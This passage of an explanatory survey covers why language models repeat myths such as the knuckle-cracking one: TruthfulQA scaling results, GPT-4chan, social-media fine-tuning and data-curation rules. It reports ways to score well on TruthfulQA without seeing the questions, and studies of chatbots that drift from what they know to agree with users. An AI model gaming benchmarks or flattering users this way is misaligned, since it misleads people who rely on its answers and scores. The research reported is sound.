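Much of the decline came from the smaller models' evasive or irrelevant answers. Among informative answers alone, the truthful share stayed between 19 and 22 percent across model sizes. Evasion doesn't explain all of it, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which didn't allow evasive answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

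Lin and colleagues blamed the training text. They distinguish two reasons for a false answer. One is that the model has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 instead of 152,643 as the product of 1241 and 123. Larger models should make fewer such mistakes. The other is that the false answer was likely in the training text, which makes it an *imitative falsehood*. Larger models should produce more of these because they predict that text better, while a small model may not have stored the superstition about mirrors.

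Large models may also have done worse because of something else about the questions, such as odd phrasing. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Scores also fell with size in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a family of open models that were not used to choose the questions.

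The choice of questions made the largest GPT-3 look worse, since the researchers had discarded questions it could answer. But on the 380 questions they had not tried on it, the average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the training text a likely cause, although the evidence comes from patterns in the answers and not from a search of the text.

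### The trend reverses

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Among the largest of these, multiple-choice scores rose with size instead of falling, but very slowly. If the trend for OpenAI's InstructGPT had continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would have scored only 48 percent, compared with 95 percent for a person. That estimate was based on three data points, and actual progress was much faster.

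Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that, by January 2025, the most capable models often had the highest scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date, was probably close to human level on a version with two answer choices. Scores also seemed to improve with size among *base models*, which have had only pretraining, but Evans and colleagues were less sure that this held when these models had to write their own answers.

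It is less clear why base models improved. A larger model learns the myth better, but it also learns the rebuttals and the kinds of writers who make them better. A question such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" may suggest that the text comes from a page that debunks myths. If so, a model would start to favor the correction as it got better at predicting text. The models may also have learned the test's questions and answers, which have been public since 2021.

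### Passing without seeing the question

High scores on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret, because a program can do well on the multiple-choice versions without knowing anything about the subject. TurnTrout (2025) showed this in *Gaming TruthfulQA* for the original version, which has one correct answer and several false ones per question. For example, in a question about whether water can be turned into wine, the options "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" and "Yes, miracles allow water to be turned into wine" both imply a third option, "Yes, water can be turned into wine". If either of the first two were correct, the third would be too, so both can be ruled out. A simple procedure that combines this kind of elimination with picking the odd one out could in theory score 79.6 percent without seeing the questions.

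Evans and colleagues responded with the two-answer version. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, and the researchers concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the extra options. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing alone scores 50 percent with two options and about 23 percent on the original.

The new version has its own weakness, which is that surface features of the answers can help identify the true ones. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length, the number of negative words and the amount of hedging. Without seeing the questions, the classifier picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 62.5 percent when the count of negative words was removed, which supports Joshi and colleagues' point that a habit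 of denying things raises the score. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a small language model that reached 83 percent after training on the answers alone.

The best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9 percent, by Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. This is a small open model, so the leaderboard is evidently a poor guide to how the strongest models perform. The score is also not directly comparable with the classifier's, because the model saw the questions and the classifier did not.

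To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that most helped their classifier. On the remaining 476 pairs, it was right 52.2 percent of the time, close to guessing. They also had a language model write 131 new questions on the same kinds of misconception, in which the false answers, rather than the true ones, were longer, more hedged and more negative. They then trained classifiers to recognise true answers from the internal activity of several models. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7 percent of the new pairs after training on the full TruthfulQA, and in 45 percent after training on the cleaned version. Classifiers that seem to detect truth may therefore have learned partly to detect denials.

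Cleaning the test does not rule out memorisation, because all 476 pairs come from the public original. A model that answers the knuckle question with the exact words "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot" may have been trained on the reference answer.

### Base models and finished chatbots

A chatbot's score reflects both pretraining and later training, but comparing it with its base model's score can help separate the two effects. Evans and colleagues found that base models scored well below chatbots of similar general ability.

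Anthropic trained an early model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. With this training, the largest versions of the model did better on TruthfulQA than smaller ones. Without it, Lin and colleagues report, larger versions did worse, as with GPT-3. The pretraining was the same, so the extra training must have made the difference. But it is not the only way to reverse the trend. DeepMind's Gopher also improved with size, and it differed in its pretraining text, which its developers had filtered more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources.

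The data used for fine-tuning also matter. *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023) compared versions of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on different collections of instructions and answers. The base model with 13 billion parameters gave truthful and informative answers to 23.6 percent of the questions. Fine-tuning on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning raised this to 35.5 percent, while fine-tuning on Self-Instruct, a collection of examples written by another language model, lowered it slightly to 22.4 percent. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well after the same fine-tuning.

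Worked reasoning examples are unlikely to contain many facts about mirrors or knuckles, so the gain probably came from a change in how the model answers. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on some truthful answers changed the answers to other questions in a similar way. If the gain did come from such a change, the myth is still in the weights, and further training could lead the model to repeat it.

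Later training can also make answers less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on what users like. The researchers gave the model positive information, negative information or none, and measured how closely its claims followed that information, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). The score fell from 0.575 before the training to 0.269 after it. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same information did not deteriorate in the same way. It could still identify what was true, but its claims depended on this less. A chatbot trained on what users like could similarly have learned that knuckle cracking is harmless and still agree with a user who thinks otherwise.

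Later training also sometimes makes no real difference. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether models could tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones. Their answers were close to guessing both before and after later training, which changed only general habits, such as how much a review's positivity affected the answer. The paper suggests that later training may not help when neither the base model nor the new data shows how to get from the available information to the answer. For a famous myth, the base model and the new data probably both show this. An obscure myth from a hobby forum may never come up in later training, so a chatbot's answer about it should stay closer to what pretraining taught.

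### The model trained on 4chan

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a model whose test results seemed to show that training on internet arguments makes models more truthful. He had fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The board is notorious for hate speech and conspiracy theories, and the model reproduced both. Yet *GPT-4chan* (ykilcher), the page that accompanied the model, reported that it significantly outperformed both GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. According to Fortune (2022), Kilcher declared in a video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". He also acknowledged that the test had shortcomings.

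GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on 4chan posts, scored 22.5 percent on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, about the same as random guessing (22.6 percent). GPT-J and GPT-3 did worse than guessing because the false options were popular misconceptions that these models had learned. According to an analysis in The Gradient, fine-tuning on 4chan most likely made the model forget some of these misconceptions, so its choices became more random. By this reasoning, fine-tuning GPT-J on meaningless strings of characters would have raised its score even more.

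GPT-4chan also scored higher when it wrote its own answers. The Gradient offers two other explanations for this. Many of the answers may have been irrelevant, and TruthfulQA counts an irrelevant answer as truthful if it contains nothing false. The automatic judge, itself a language model, was also trained on very different answers, so it may have misjudged answers written in 4chan's style.

The board's contrariness could have contributed too. Kilcher described its posts as full of "deep distrust of any information whatsoever", and a model that imitates them may be quick to deny whatever a question suggests. Namjoo and colleagues showed with their classifier that such denials score well on TruthfulQA. One could test this explanation by fine-tuning GPT-J on the same posts with the words shuffled, which would cause forgetting without teaching the model to argue.

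A more recent experiment had the opposite result. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write nearly everything. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of Reddit samples. They did both at three strengths of fine-tuning.

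| Model | Original multiple-choice score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.6% |
| GPT-4chan | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 36.6% |
| The same after fine-tuning on Reddit | 20.9–21.4% |
| The same after fine-tuning on Moltbook | 18.7–23.1% |

GPT-J's score rose from below the level of guessing, while Qwen's fell from above it, and both ended close to it. Forgetting could explain both results, if GPT-J lost misconceptions and Qwen lost the effects of its chat training. But a model can score near 23 percent by getting some questions right and choosing the popular myth on the rest, so the score alone doesn't show that Qwen was guessing.

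Brach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on social media in general makes models less truthful. Their experiment can't show that social media caused the drop, because they did not fine-tune a model on other text, such as encyclopedia articles, for comparison. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions also lowered the score. The training data for the Moltbook models also included posts but not the comments below them, so it contained few of the arguments that make up a thread.

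Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to a quarter of the total. The models' average score on eight general tests stayed at 51 or 52 percent across these mixtures. Forum text evidently need not damage a model's general abilities, at least at this size, but the researchers did not test the models on misconceptions.

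### Correct answers under pressure

A model that answers a plain question correctly may change its answer when the prompt suggests that everyone believes the myth. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence*, collected 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading text to the prompt cut its accuracy from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after reading messages in which others agreed on Palis.

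Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts. They wrote about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and sampled the model's answers repeatedly. If p is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related ones, the fact's score is

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

The second part is a geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one share is low. Suppose a model always answers that knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis. It is right 90 percent of the time about both the cause of the noise and the real risk factors, but only 10 percent of the time when the worried pianist asks for advice. The score is 0.43. If the advice were also right 90 percent of the time, the score would be 0.9.

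Xu and colleagues then took the facts that each model always got right and tested whether misleading text changed its answers. They compared the 35 percent of these facts with the highest scores to the 35 percent with the lowest. In one kind of test, the model read a discussion in which other participants either gave the wrong answer or only made true statements about a plausible alternative to the right one. The table shows how far accuracy fell in tests with a single piece of misleading text.

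| Model | Low-scoring facts | High-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 points | 17.6 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6 points | 11.3 points |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3 points | 18.7 points |

As the number of opposing voices grew, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 76 to 60 percent on low-scoring facts and from 90 to 80 percent on high-scoring ones. The reasoning version often declined to answer when pressed on a low-scoring fact. Related knowledge is clearly correlated with stability, but it may not be the whole cause. Models probably know more about subjects that come up often in training, and that frequency could make a fact stable in other ways.

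These were general facts about science, culture and sport, and myths could mislead a model more easily or less easily. Training data seldom contains the claim that Palis held Viana's post, but it contains many claims that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, so a prompt that repeats the myth pushes the model towards an answer that was already likely. But training data also contains replies that reject the myth. If the model has learned to follow the claim with a rebuttal, a user who brings up the myth could make the correct answer more likely.

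Pushback from a user adds social pressure, because chatbots learn from people's ratings and people tend to like agreement. The study by Ying and colleagues included cases in which a chat model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A chatbot may therefore be more likely to accept a myth from a user who replies "I'm a nurse, and it definitely causes arthritis" than from a pasted thread that states the myth more often.

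### Which texts caused the answer

None of these tests can show which training texts caused an answer. If a model answers that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, it may have learned this from pages that repeat the myth, or it may have learned that questions of the form "What happens if you do this a lot?" are usually answered with a warning. Lin and colleagues' trivia questions help rule out a problem with the wording, but not a general expectation of harm. A correct answer could likewise come from comments like r_ortega's, Wikipedia's list of misconceptions, chat training or a leaked copy of TruthfulQA.

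To find out why a model repeats or rejects a myth, researchers need its training text, which is public for some open models, such as OLMo and Pythia. They could start by counting the pages that assert the myth and the pages that deny it. The counts would only show a correlation with the model's answers, because myths that people often repeat may also be more plausible or easier to state.

A stronger test is to remove the relevant pages and train the model again, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions. For the knuckle myth, researchers could train one model without the pages that assert it and another without the pages that rebut it. If the false answer disappeared only in the first model, the pages asserting the myth would be the likely cause. If it became more common in the second, the rebuttals must have been making it less common. This would measure the effect of each group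 of pages, but not of a single thread. Removing gardenpath's comments would probably change the answer too little to detect, because so many other pages make the same claim.

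## What data curators can change

*Data curators*, the people who prepare training text, write rules and apply them to hundreds of millions of comments rather than judging each thread. A single thread has too little effect on a model to detect, but a rule that drops slightly more rebuttals than myths could change the ratio of myths to rebuttals for every folk claim at once. Curators usually choose between rules by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their scores on general tests, which seldom measure whether a model believes a myth.

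The table applies some common rules, one at a time, to the ten comments about knuckles.

| Rule | Comments for the myth | Comments against it | Myth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Drop comments with fewer than 3 votes | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Keep only the comment with the most votes | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Drop comments under 500 characters | 0 | 0 | |
| Drop near-copies of earlier comments | 5 | 4 | 56% |
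| Drop paragraphs that occur word for word elsewhere | 6 | 1 | 86% |

These figures assume that the comments supporting the myth are short and that only the three brief denials have exact copies elsewhere on the web.

### Votes and length

In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to filter WebText, GPT-2's training text, which consisted of web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. People may upvote a page for being funny as much as for being right. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens from a project led by Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini. Its curators used votes to filter the comments themselves. They started with 378 million Reddit posts and comments and dropped every comment whose upvotes minus downvotes came to less than three.

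They did not treat votes as a sign of truth. Their reasons were that low scores are more common deep in a thread and on comments likely to provoke emotional arguments. Both could apply to rebuttals. A correction comes after the claim, often one level below it, so fewer people probably see and vote on it. In the knuckle thread, the three-vote limit removes only tidepool's "Wrong". A limit of ten would leave three comments for the myth and one against it.

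The curators also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400. r_ortega's comment has about 250 characters, so this rule would remove everything in the knuckle thread unless mo_k's story about the grandmother was long enough to keep. The rule may help rebuttals more than the vote limit hurts them. A rebuttal with evidence or a replacement explanation takes more room than a myth, which fits into one short sentence, so long comments may include more of the better rebuttals.

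Both rules take little compute to run. The tests in *Dolma* cover reading, science and common sense but not misconceptions, so they can't show whether either rule changed what models believe about myths.

### What quality classifiers select

Most web pages have no votes, so curators train a classifier to estimate their quality. The best-known example is from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark in which researchers keep the model and training method fixed and vary only the training text. Its classifier scores a page by its words and pairs of neighboring words. The curators trained it to distinguish 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and half came from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

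The curators joined the question in each forum thread to the answer with the most votes. They used only threads with at least three comments and a top answer with at least five votes. If someone had posted the knuckle thread there, the example of good text would probably have been the question followed by gardenpath's myth, which has 41 votes.

One bad example among 200,000 has little effect on the classifier, because it learns general patterns of wording. For the same reason, it can barely distinguish true claims from false ones. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" contain nearly the same words. Popularity influences which examples are chosen, but the classifier mostly learns their style. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mainly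 instructions and questions with answers, unlike the prose of books and encyclopedias.

The method works well by the benchmark's own measure, which averages scores on 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. The curators trained classifiers on different sets of good examples, kept the top 10 percent of pages each time, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on those pages.

| Good examples | Average score |
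|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText, contains pages that Reddit users had voted for, and these were the least useful examples of good text. The best method has the drawback of discarding nine pages in ten, but keeping 20 percent instead lowered the score to 38.7. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a later open model whose developers filtered even more strictly for a late stage of training. They kept only web pages in the top 7 percent that also passed a second classifier, which left 752 billion tokens.

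*DataComp-LM* does include a test of misconceptions, with 219 true-or-false questions, but it is one of 53 tests in a broader average and is not among the 22. It would also be a poor guide for choosing filters, because with so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. In *OLMoE* (2024), a report on another open model, the models compared score 55 to 63 percent, while guessing scores 50.

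Other evidence also suggests that classifiers select for style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Three classifiers rated both versions for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a common cut-off of 3, roughly 5 to 7 percent of the pages failed the filter before the rewriting and passed it afterwards. The rewriting may have introduced some errors, but it probably didn't make that many pages more educational.

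Part of the problem comes from the language models whose ratings these classifiers are trained to reproduce. People rated 100 documents whose scores had changed sharply after the rewriting an average of 0.77 points lower than a language model did.

Classifiers can pick up other irrelevant features. One in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) learned to rate short texts higher because its good examples were shorter than its bad ones. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same kinds of examples as *DataComp-LM* used and found that it gave some well-written, informative pages a score of zero, probably because they resembled news articles instead of questions and answers.

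This preference could help against some myths, since pages that correct them often start with a question. But a health site can answer the same question with the myth in equally good prose, and the classifier would probably accept both pages. It would at least treat a whole thread as one page, so it would keep or remove the myth and its rebuttals together.

### Selecting for accuracy

The quality criteria in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, are closer to a test of truth. The developers had a language model rate web pages as low, medium or high quality, partly by whether the content was factually reliable and drew on credible sources. They trained a smaller classifier to predict these ratings, and it reached an F1 score of 75 percent. They then used the classifier to drop some pages and give others more weight.

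This score measures how well the classifier reproduces the ratings, which could be wrong. A language model that has learned the knuckle myth as fact would not lower a page's rating for repeating it. The filter would then remove clumsy, varied mistakes and leave the consistent ones, which don't cancel out.

People might judge accuracy better, but *DataComp-LM* gives a reason for caution about human ratings in general. Sixteen AI students and professors rated 499 documents for their usefulness in training. The filter that agreed with them best, a language model given a list of criteria, led to a score of 28.5, while several simple classifiers that agreed with them less led to scores above 31. But the raters were told to judge usefulness and harmful content, not truth, so the result doesn't show that ratings of accuracy would fail.

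Fine-tuning a model on claims it rates as true can make its writing more factual than fine-tuning it on claims supported by trusted documents. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared these two ways of filtering data. The set filtered by the model's own ratings contained more unsupported claims, yet models trained on it wrote more factual text when the researchers checked it against the same kinds of documents. Training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned may also teach it to make claims with no basis in what it has learned.

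This is one of the few filtering experiments that measure whether a model's output is true. The better method has a weakness with myths, though, because a model that already believes a myth would keep it in the data. Checking claims against external documents would catch the myth. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning, and checking every claim in a pretraining collection would take far more work.

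### Cutting a thread into pieces

A Reddit thread branches, but a model processes text as a single sequence, so curators must decide how to flatten the thread. *Dolma* compared three formats.

| Format | What one document contains |
|---|---|
| Single comments | One comment or one opening post |
| Partial threads | A chain of comments and replies, up to a limited depth, without the opening post |
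| Full threads | The opening post and every comment, indented to show who replies to whom |

The curators trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on each format, and the models trained on single comments did best. The main evidence is their scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The other tests cover areas such as school science and reading. The curators suspect that the threads' artificial formatting harmed the models, or that threads contain too many short, repetitive comments.

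The ranking could be different for myths. All six comments supporting the knuckle myth make sense as separate documents, but the three short denials do not, so r_ortega's comment is the only rebuttal that readers could still understand.

Splitting threads into single comments also makes the model learn more from repetitions of the myth. rustybike's near-copy no longer has gardenpath's comment above it, so the model can't predict it from the context. The model also learns more from r_ortega's comment for the same reason. But a model trained only on single comments gets less training in objecting when somebody states a myth.

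Dolma's minimum length already removes short denials, so splitting threads into single comments does less damage there than it would in a collection that keeps short denials. The length limit may be why single comments are a reasonable choice for Dolma.

Meta's developers chose another format for OPT, an open model from 2022. According to *Dolma*, they kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut their Reddit data by 66 percent. Long chains are often arguments, so this format may keep claims and replies together. But it would lose r_ortega's comment if that comment answered the question directly and nobody replied to it.

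A simple compromise would be to repeat the question above each comment, as *DataComp-LM* did with the top answers it used as good examples. "No it doesn't" and "That's a myth" would then make sense, though "Wrong" would still be ambiguous. A thread with ten comments would need ten copies of the question. To test this, researchers could train models on the same threads in each format and then ask them neutral questions about the myths.

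### Deleting repeated text

Duplicates reduce variety and encourage models to memorise exact wording, so curators delete them. In *DataComp-LM*, models with 1 billion parameters scored 24.7 on 22 tests without deletion. The best deletion methods raised the score to 26.8 and removed 26 to 41 percent of the tokens. How deletion affects a myth depends on what counts as a duplicate.

For web pages, the *Dolma* curators deleted every paragraph that exactly matched an earlier one, about 19 percent of all paragraphs. If a forum page shows each comment as a paragraph, this rule would delete nearly all copies of short denials such as "That's a myth" and "Wrong," which probably appear on many pages. rustybike's comment would stay because it differs slightly from gardenpath's. The thread would be left with six comments for the myth and one against it, although the three deleted denials are the least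 informative.

The rule in *DataComp-LM* has a different effect. It keeps paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens and deletes a longer one if more than 80 percent of its 13-token sequences have occurred before. The curators first tried a minimum of 5 tokens, but this damaged lists, such as the ingredients in recipes. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, were 32.5 with the 5-token minimum and 44.3 with the 13-token one, though the two runs also differed in how the curators divided up the collection.

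This rule doesn't remove repeated sentences as short as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", or the short denials of it. A careful refutation that people copy from site to site is long enough that the rule removes most of its copies. The curators ran the rule separately on 100 parts of the collection, so up to 100 copies of the refutation could remain. That may be plenty for a well-known correction, but the myth can still appear any number of times.

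Near-copies are harder to find. One common method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens and looks for pairs that share about 80 percent of them. Applied to each comment in the knuckle thread, it might remove rustybike's comment, which would help the rebuttals slightly. But when the *DataComp-LM* curators ran a version of MinHash on their finished collection, it marked 85 percent of the documents for removal. These duplicates did not seem to have hurt the models' scores.

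None of these methods removes a claim that people restate in their own words, so mo_k's story about the grandmother would remain. *DataComp-LM* also tried deleting documents with similar meanings, which lowered the score on the 22 tests from 27.5 to 27.1. A better version of this method would still have to avoid treating a myth and its rebuttal as duplicates, since they are about the same thing.

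### Rewriting threads as questions and answers

Curators can also have a language model turn a thread into new text. The training data described in *Olmo 3* (2025) includes Reddit To Flashcards, a set of synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit. The developers used 5.9 billion of its 21.6 billion tokens in *midtraining*, a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining and uses 100 billion tokens of selected text. The main drawback is the computation needed to generate the full set, most of which the developers left out of the final mix.

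Rewriting a thread as flashcards can solve several problems at once, because each flashcard makes sense alone and puts the question before the answer, in the order people need. But a flashcard with one answer has no room for an argument, so the language model writing it has to settle the disagreement. It could turn the knuckle thread into any of these answers to "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?"

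| How the model settles the disagreement | Answer on the flashcard |
|---|---|
| It follows the majority or the votes | "Yes, over time it can lead to arthritis." |
| It relies on what it already believes | "No, the noise has to do with a gas bubble." |
| It reports the disagreement | "Many people think so, but a comparison of hand X-rays found no link." |

The second approach works well for famous myths that the rewriting model already rejects. But if the model believes an obscure myth, it could turn a hundred varied arguments into a hundred cards with the same wrong answer. The cards would also lack the user names, votes and spelling that might have helped the next model discount the claim. The third approach keeps the evidence and shows that people disagree, but it repeats some of the myth.

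Telling a model to preserve a page's content when rewriting it doesn't solve this problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave their model such instructions, so a page that stated a myth should still have stated it after the rewrite, in the style of an encyclopedia. That style would make the myth more likely to pass a quality filter, and models also tend to favor formal texts slightly when accounts conflict.

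Correcting the figures in a false claim may not be enough either. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models did not learn the inflated number of arrests but still generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson. When the researchers kept the number at 24 and varied the wording, the misleading wording alone was enough to make the models produce that claim.

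*Olmo 3* compared training data by testing models on subjects such as mathematics, science and medicine. Two of the tests use medical questions, so they measure some factual knowledge about health. But a model could know the right drug for arthritis and still believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

### Labels on documents

Curators can label a document with its source without changing the text. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document for the first 90 percent of training. The last 10 percent has no labels, so the model also learns to work without them. The method takes little extra work or compute, because most web collections already record each document's address and a label adds only a few tokens.

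In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on pages labeled with their full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to reach the average score on nine tests that a model trained without labels reached with 100 billion. Labels for a page's quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores help only if they are fine-grained. Using addresses and fine-grained scores together sped up early learning but did not improve the final result.

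Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on text from artificial grammars. The labels helped when a prompt was long enough for the model to infer what kind of text it was reading, and hurt when the prompt contained too little information. A one-line question about knuckles could contain too little.

These results concern general ability and the speed of learning, not whether models trust accurate sources more. The experiments with source labels on invented facts make it plausible that labels could increase that trust. A web address can distinguish a hospital's site from a forum, but it can't distinguish gardenpath from r_ortega, because their comments share an address. Curators would have to put a name or a record of past accuracy above each comment. Vote counts would be easier to add, but they would favor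 gardenpath.

Labels have also reduced toxic writing. In their work with 4chan posts, Li and colleagues tested two methods by Prabhumoye and colleagues that add toxicity labels to the training text and then use the prompt to ask for non-toxic text. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the labels lowered a model's score from 41 to between 19 and 22 on one test, but only from 31 to between 28 and 30 on another. Software can estimate toxicity from a text's wording much more easily than it can estimate truth.

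### Keeping bad text

Li and colleagues ran the 4chan experiment mainly to find out whether toxic training text makes toxic writing easier to prevent later. To correct the finished models, they found directions for toxicity, similar to truth directions, in the activity of 30 attention heads, the small units that make up the attention system. They then used *steering*, which means they shifted that activity away from toxicity while the models wrote.

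| Training text | Toxicity, no steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained on clean text before steering, but much less toxic after it. This advantage shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so correcting it interferes less with everything else. Consistent with this, a simple classifier detected toxicity slightly better from the activity of a model trained on 25 percent 4chan data than from that of one trained on clean text.

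However, strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising the loss from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. Weak steering raised it by only 0.03 in both. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers also worked better on the 4chan model, which ended with a toxicity score of 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples made little difference.

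The older argument for filtering is that later training may not fully remove what a model has learned. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), further training on non-toxic text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but they still produced toxic text in response to certain prompts. Anyone who can download a model can also run it without steering, in which case the 4chan model was the worse of the two.

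The evidence is mixed on how filtering out toxic text affects a model's general ability. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that it lowered scores on most kinds of question answering. But *Dolma* reports generally better scores with a strict toxicity filter, which removed 29 to 35 percent of the text, than with a lenient one, which removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent. The curators still chose the lenient filter to keep enough text. The studies used different filters and collections, so they don't show which policy is generally better.

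The benefit of keeping toxic text probably does not carry over to myths. Toxic text often has recognisable wording, but a polite statement of the knuckle myth looks like any other health advice. Steering relies on a difference in the model's internal representations, and classifiers could not distinguish the most plausible false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted from true ones.

A better reason to keep some myths is that their rebuttals are often on the same page. A filter that removed every page mentioning both knuckle cracking and arthritis would delete r_ortega's comment along with gardenpath's. The model would then have little evidence either way and might fall back on a general expectation that such habits are harmful. Keeping the page could also teach the model how people object to the myth.

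Researchers could test how the choice of training pages affects later correction by training one model without any pages about a set of myths, a second with the myths alone, and a third with the myths and their rebuttals, then applying the same correction to all three. Direct questions would not be enough to judge the result. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false documents about capital cities and had them play a game that depended on the answers. Even when a model answered the direct question correctly, the false documents still biased its choices in the game towards the wrong city.
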